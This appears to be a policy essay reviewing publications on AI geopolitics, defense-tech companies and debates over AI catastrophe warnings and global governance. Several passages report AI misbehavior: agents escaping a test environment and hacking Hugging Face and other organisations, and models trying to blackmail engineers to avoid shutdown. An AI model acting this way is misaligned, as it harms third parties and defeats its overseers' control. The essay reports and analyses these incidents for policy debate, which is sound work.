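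On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up with 143 employees, released R1, an open-weight model that competed with the best American ones. Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value, about $600 billion, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. Many commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

In *Un « moment DeepSeek » ?*, Pajot (2025) thought it was out of proportion to compare DeepSeek's R1 model to Sputnik. Sputnik was a scientific first, whereas R1 made existing techniques more efficient. DeepSeek divided the model into "expert" parts and used only the relevant ones for each request. Pajot also linked R1 to the spread of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. American companies could copy these methods, so he saw no threat to their lead.

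Pajot also doubted DeepSeek's figures. The company put its training cost at about $6 million, which left out its data centers, salaries and earlier research. He found an outside estimate of $1.6 billion in investment more plausible, though the two figures measure different things and could both be right.

DeepSeek said it had used Nvidia's H800 chips, which were less powerful than the H100 chips that Washington wanted to keep from China. If this was true, its engineers had made up for the weaker chips. If it wasn't, DeepSeek had stockpiled H100s or bought smuggled ones. Pajot thought either explanation cast doubt on the US export controls, though he allowed that the controls might have kept R1 from being better.

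He thought the real shock was to the belief that the company with the most computing power must win. Efficient methods gave Europeans a better chance with small, specialized models, especially if they shared their computing power and published their work. But he acknowledged that the industry still depended on advanced chips, and that distillation hadn't yet produced models far better than those it copied.

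Pajot was right about Sputnik, since even the best Chinese open-weight models remain some months behind the American leaders. He was wrong to suggest that language models were reaching their limits. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public models could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. When his paper came out in March 2025, the figure was about an hour, on an easier set of tasks.

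The gap in computing power between the United States and China is much wider than the gap between their models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI (November 2026) estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. This compares only two sites, but the causes are national. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

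The central question in Pajot's argument is whether computing power or efficient, open methods decide AI power. The small gap between American and Chinese models suggests that methods matter more, since Chinese companies have stayed close with worse hardware. But both sides can use a published method. If it halves the computing power needed to train a model, the side with fourteen times as much computing power keeps the same relative advantage. Distillation also requires a better model to learn from, so it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

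The evidence so far suggests that computing power largely decides who leads, while open methods keep others from falling far behind. This view would be much weaker if a Chinese model took the lead with far fewer chips, or if China's lag kept shrinking while the hardware gap grew.

The answer also depends on what AI power means. A country needs enough chips if it wants to run millions of AI agents for its army or its scientists. But it can gain some influence abroad by giving models away, since users elsewhere supply the computing power. Pajot sees this as part of China's strategy, especially towards emerging countries.

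### Do private companies now share in state power?

The rivalry has brought Silicon Valley back into defense work. Ifri's *Le virage militaire de la tech*, a September 2026 study, describes a growing number of Pentagon contracts with companies such as Google, Anthropic, Meta, Palantir and Anduril. In Europe, Mistral, Helsing and Quantum Systems belong to a younger defense technology industry. The study identifies a risk to state sovereignty and democracy, particularly in Europe, which relies on American infrastructure. It also notes that Silicon Valley has military origins, which its counterculture image often hides. The American state helped create the industry it now buys from, which weakens the idea of a sudden transfer of power.

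In *Europe at the Crossroads of DefTech*, which Ifri published in February 2026, Alexandre Papaemmanuel and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde quote Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, who wanted the United States to become "the world gun store" instead of the world's police. They take this as an ambition to dominate the arms market, at least in the West. A company that sells weapons run by software can keep some hold over the buyer after the sale, because the buyer needs updates. However, older arms makers had a similar hold through spare parts, and Washington decides which weapons they may export.

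De Roucy-Rochegonde's article of 8 September 2026, *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, draws on Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and warns that humans could quickly lose control over whole parts of military operations. AI is changing the character of war (how armies fight), but whether it changes the nature of war (what war fundamentally is) remains in dispute. The article adds less to the case about companies, because the danger it describes would exist even if a state had built all the machines itself.

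Julien Nocetti gives the best evidence that companies hold power of their own. In Politique étrangère's *3 questions à Julien Nocetti* (2026), he recalls that Microsoft helped move Ukrainian government data to its servers elsewhere in Europe, while SpaceX's Starlink satellites became essential to Ukrainian military communications. No government had ordered the companies to take part, and Elon Musk's decisions about Starlink could affect Ukrainian operations without a clear mandate from any state. Nocetti says that the companies have a de facto veto because armies depend on their infrastructure. He doesn't call this privatized war, since the companies don't do the fighting.

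The strongest objection is that a company's home government can overrule it, as Washington did with Anthropic in June 2026. Anu Bradford accepts in *How Technology Is Reshaping the World Order* (June 2026) that AI gives large companies unprecedented power, but argues that states still have the means to regulate them.

Companies may not even know how an army uses their products, and without that knowledge they can't veto an operation. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

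American technology companies have much more power over Ukraine or Europe than over Washington. Some of their apparent power belongs to the American government, which has chosen not to use it. Nocetti wants contracts that guarantee service in wartime and rules that require political approval before a company cuts service off. European governments can write wartime guarantees into their own contracts, but an order from Washington would still override them.

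## Are warnings of AI catastrophe a guide to policy or a tool of power?

Benjamin Pajot, an associate researcher at the Center, has argued since 2024 that warnings of AI catastrophe are useful to the companies that build AI. In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, an engineer at Anthropic resigned over the risks the industry was taking, and the companies themselves called for a slowdown. Pajot saw corporate strategy behind the new agreement on safety. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, judged the industry's habits worse than aviation's.

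### Pajot's case against the warnings

In *Les risques de l'IA*, Pajot (2024) describes two camps in Silicon Valley. One promises abundance and wants AI to develop faster. The other warns that AI could wipe out humanity. Pajot links this second camp to effective altruism, a movement increasingly focused on threats to humanity's long-term future. He thinks the two camps have much in common. Both expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a human can, and the same people sometimes speak for both. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have warned about AGI while racing to build it.

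Pajot sees several ways in which a company can profit from alarm. It can use rules to hold back competitors, since small companies find it harder to pay for licenses and safety declarations, and limits on open-weight models hurt those that give their models away. He is also suspicious of calls for a pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking for one. Musk helped to fund the institute and signed the letter while running companies that competed with the leaders in AI. Companies' interests vary, however, because a pause helps those that are behind, while licenses protect those that are ahead.

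Alarm about extinction can also distract regulators from taxes, copyright and the social effects of AI. Pajot cites press reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation he describes as close to the industry, had paid for a network of advisers in Congress. He adds that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the main points of the extinction argument in a major speech in 2023.

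Pajot gives a different explanation for how companies attract money. In his account, fear of falling behind China encourages investment and gives companies an argument against regulation, which Altman used before the US Senate in May 2023. The promise of AGI adds to the excitement, but Pajot doesn't claim that warnings of extinction attract investors.

He wants regulators to deal with existing harms first. On disinformation, he cites automated calls in New Hampshire that imitated Joe Biden's voice to discourage Democrats from voting. On market concentration, he reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2022, much of which returned to them as payment for cloud computing. On the environment, he mistakenly says that one request to a chatbot uses half a liter of water. The estimate he cites was for a conversation of some 20 to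 50 questions, so people can exaggerate present harms too.

Pajot called some worries about future dangers legitimate, including those about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Early studies had found that chatbots gave would-be attackers little help with biological weapons, which also require laboratories and equipment, but he wanted this research to continue.

### The case for taking the warnings seriously

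On 8 June 2026 the Center hosted a debate between Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made modern AI possible, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral. Ifri's *AI and Systemic Risks* described the topic as how to anticipate, manage and reduce AI's systemic risks internationally. Pajot's question of who profits applies to both men. Mistral releases open-weight models, so Mensch has a commercial reason to oppose strict limits on them. Hinton left Google in 2023 and then warned that future versions of the technology threatened humanity. His departure makes it harder to argue that his views serve an employer.

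In a July 2025 interview, summarized in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20 percent. He compared current AI to a cute tiger cub, which is easy to handle only until it grows up. He also disagreed with Yann LeCun, a more optimistic pioneer of the field, and pointed out that language models had already tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Such behavior is evidence that a model can work against the people in charge of it. But it is not enough to determine whether the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent or 2 percent, and Hinton's figure remains a personal judgment.

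CeSIA's argument depends less on the exact number. Its *Attachez vos ceintures* describes the 1,389-page European safety standard for large aircraft, which requires any failure that could destroy the plane to have a probability below one in a billion per hour of flight. At that limit, an aircraft flying without a break would suffer such a failure about once in 114,000 years.

Hinton's estimate works out at roughly one in a million per hour, a thousand times the aviation limit. Even if he overestimated the risk by a factor of a thousand, AI would only just meet a standard meant to protect a few hundred passengers. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can test aircraft parts and study past crashes, while nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. But aviation rules put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, so a regulator can keep a new plane on the ground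 without proof that it will crash.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an OpenAI system got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Hack de Hugging Face* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize what had happened. *Le storytelling autour de la sécurité des agents IA* (Manach, 2026) later criticized the company for having people without the relevant experience analyze the attack.

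In *L'IA hors de sa boîte*, Pajot (2026) blames the incident mainly on OpenAI's inadequate security settings. He accuses the company of shifting responsibility onto "agentic AI", systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The briefing also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. A company that presents its own mistake as the arrival of a dangerous new kind of machine avoids blame and makes its product sound powerful.

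He is right to hold OpenAI responsible, but this doesn't refute the warnings, because people who fear a loss of control expect it to happen partly through human carelessness. Poor settings can explain how the agents got out, but not why they attacked another company once they could, which ordinary software doesn't do when someone forgets to restrict it.

OpenAI wasn't the only company with this problem. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organizations during testing, as PBS noted in its coverage of the resignation. Two competitors with separate security teams had similar failures, so OpenAI's settings are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Both companies may have been careless, which would strengthen the argument for outside inspection.

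The incident is much weaker evidence of extinction risk. It shows that AI agents can cause harm outside a test without anyone intending it, and that their owner may not notice for days, but not that the agents had lasting aims of their own or that people would be unable to stop them. A rule requiring developers to contain their agents and report any escape quickly would make sense on either Pajot's reading or CeSIA's.

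### Interested speakers can be right

Pajot's argument about motives affects how much a warning should count. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real. Suppose also that AI companies would warn about it 90 percent of the time if it were real and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, because warnings are good for business. Their warnings should then raise the estimate only to about 14 percent. The companies' interest makes their warnings weak evidence of danger, but it is no reason to think AI is safe.

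Warnings deserve more weight when the speaker gives something up to make them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a British software engineer who had also worked for OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were gambling with people's lives, and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of this decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In *L'IA hors de sa boîte*, Pajot calls him inexperienced, but other accounts identify him as one of the developers of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

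Coxon's claim is partly about what his colleagues believe, so his own experience matters less than it seems. Ara's *An Anthropic engineer resigns due to fear of AI* (2026) supports that part of the claim, reporting that Anthropic's head of alignment science, who leads research on making AI do what people intend, put the chance of such a disaster above 10 percent. This makes it less likely that the fear is only a sales pitch, though it could be sincere and still wrong.

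Financial interests make Coxon's motives harder to judge. He denied that his post was a "marketing stunt", and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. An employee who leaves before a share sale may give up a lot of money, but would normally keep any shares already earned.

The companies' private behavior is also ambiguous. *Les géants de l'IA préparent déjà l'après-catastrophe* (Baba Aissa, 2026) cites a report by the American news site Axios that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were rehearsing the political crisis that would follow a first major AI accident. They apparently consider an accident possible, but rehearsing the crisis also prepares them to influence the rules that would follow, which is what Pajot worries about.

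### Who gains from a slowdown?

By September 2026, calls for restraint were coming from the top of the industry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged AI companies to slow down, according to SiliconANGLE, and a group of researchers had signed an open letter in July about the risks of models that improve themselves. OpenAI had already suggested that the industry might have to slow down as it approached this point. CeSIA remarked drily in *La dernière invention ?* that the two leading companies were saying they might have to stop what they were doing, while continuing to do it. It noted that leading researchers had long wanted such vague intentions turned into formal obligations.

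Pajot and CeSIA both distrust voluntary promises, but they differ over what the companies' support for regulation means. In 2024 Pajot accused the companies of pretending to want rules while lobbying against them. In 2026 he suggested that their demand for rules might be a way to capture the regulators. Both accusations could be true, but together they make his theory hard to test, since a company looks guilty whether it opposes regulation or supports it.

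A better test is whether a company accepts restraints that hurt its own interests. Anthropic partly met this test when it stopped some of its AI training after the hacks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Because the pause was partial and followed the company's own failures, it is modest evidence of good faith.

The design of a rule also affects who benefits. If every developer had to buy a €10 million safety audit, it would cost a company with €10 billion in revenue 0.1 percent of that revenue, and a company with €100 million in revenue 10 percent. A rule that applies only to the most powerful models avoids most of this problem. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, partly does this. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it places extra duties on the developers of such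 models.

The same law is evidence against Pajot's claim that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms. The EU negotiated much of it in 2023, when such talk was at its height, yet most of its provisions deal with present uses of AI, such as hiring, credit and policing. Pajot records that critics accused Paris and Berlin of trying to weaken the draft, and that OpenAI lobbied against parts of it. The main pressure on the law came from people who wanted less regulation and had national champions or products to protect. His claim may fit the United States better, where Congress had passed no comparable law.

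### What has dated since 2024

Pajot wrote in 2024 that AI models still struggled with varied tasks and even with some fairly elementary problems. He thought that generative AI might enter another "winter", a long period of stalled progress, but it didn't. The length of tasks that models can complete has risen rapidly, which is hard to reconcile with his picture of weak models. He also observed that nobody knew of a large cyberattack carried out with generative AI. Since then, in the Hugging Face incident, AI agents have attacked a company without anyone asking them to.

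Pajot wrote in *L’IA dans sa bulle* (December 2025) that calling generative AI a bubble had become commonplace. That argument doesn't depend on the models being weak, since investors can overpay for a technology that works, as many did for railways in the nineteenth century.

His view of China has held up better. He wrote that nobody had shown that China was overtaking the United States in generative AI, and that American companies exaggerated the threat to avoid regulation. China still hasn't taken the lead, but the gap is now small enough that American officials have a stronger case than in 2024 for worrying that a long pause would let China catch up.

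These changes don't undermine his account of corporate motives, but they weaken the policy conclusion he draws from it. When models were poor and likely to stagnate, a regulator could put off dealing with the largest risks without much danger. Now that capable agents are already escaping from tests, waiting is risky, and a regulator can address those risks alongside election fakes and water use.

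### De Roucy-Rochegonde's plan for global rules

The Center's director, De Roucy-Rochegonde, shares some of Pajot's suspicion. In *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?* (2025), she calls talk about AI risk "something of a competitive sport" and writes that the digital giants draw attention to sometimes outlandish long-term threats. But she adds that demands for oversight result directly from people taking such threats into account, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that alarm mainly distracts regulators.

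In her study, she argues that countries can't regulate AI separately, because its supply chains cross borders and the technology spreads easily. She describes three blocs. The European Union has the AI Act and hopes other countries will copy it, China wants to lead global AI governance, and in the United States she sees attempts at regulation being undermined. There is also a patchwork of international efforts, including a voluntary code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies and the summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. She fears the result will be inconsistent rules and overlapping talks.

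She proposes a framework that includes many more countries, since those that help write the rules are more likely to accept them. The framework would coordinate with national laws, turn general principles into technical requirements and adapt as AI changes. She also considers what kind of international body should be in charge.

The technical step is essential. De Roucy-Rochegonde describes a study which found that facial recognition systems used by American police were more likely to wrongly incriminate African Americans. The principle that "AI must be fair" gives an engineer little guidance on how to fix this, but an inspector can check whether a system stays within a set limit on the difference in error rates between groups.

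Her other aims conflict with each other. A framework that needs the agreement of a hundred governments is hard to change quickly, while one that experts can update every few months gives most governments little say. Aviation partly solves this by having states agree on broad duties and leaving the details to technical bodies, but governments haven't yet agreed on the duties for AI.

### From the Paris summit to the Security Council

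De Roucy-Rochegonde called the AI Action Summit of February 2025 an unprecedented chance to agree on a vision of "sustainable and inclusive" governance. France had replaced "safety" in the summit's name with "action", which she took as a sign of the tension between AI's risks and its opportunities. Pajot had expected a similar change, writing in 2024 that France would want to involve civil society, widen the subject and balance safety with support for entrepreneurs.

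The summit produced a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, almost the words she had used. About sixty countries signed it, including France, China and India, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

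The declaration had many signatories, but the United States, which has legal power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did not sign. China's signature was worth having, although the declaration was not binding.

Investment was the more tangible result. Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private money for AI in France, more than four times what the AI Commission had asked the state to spend over five years. Von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion across the EU. AI companies may have an interest in playing up the danger of AI, but France was courting investors, which gave it a reason to minimize the danger and prefer "action" to "safety".

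Later meetings did not fully return to the original subject. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, had "impact" in its title. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. These bodies meet de Roucy-Rochegonde's wish for inclusion better than the summits do, but they can only advise.

Companies have also moved closer to the negotiations. The G7 summit of 15 to 17 June 2026 opened in France three days after Washington's order against Anthropic. The leaders had lunch with Altman, Mensch, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis to discuss how to benefit from AI while limiting its risks. According to CeSIA, the G7 had never before invited the heads of large AI companies to the leaders' table. Governments need what these executives know about their own systems, but a lunch lets companies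 present their views to leaders without obliging them to disclose anything.

In October 2026 France took the issue to the UN Security Council. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) presents the French foreign minister's account of what the review calls an unprecedented series of events there. With only fifteen members, the Council is much less inclusive than the summits, but it can impose obligations on every country in the UN. Each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, so binding rules on AI would need at least the tacit consent of the United States, which refused to sign a non-binding declaration in Paris.
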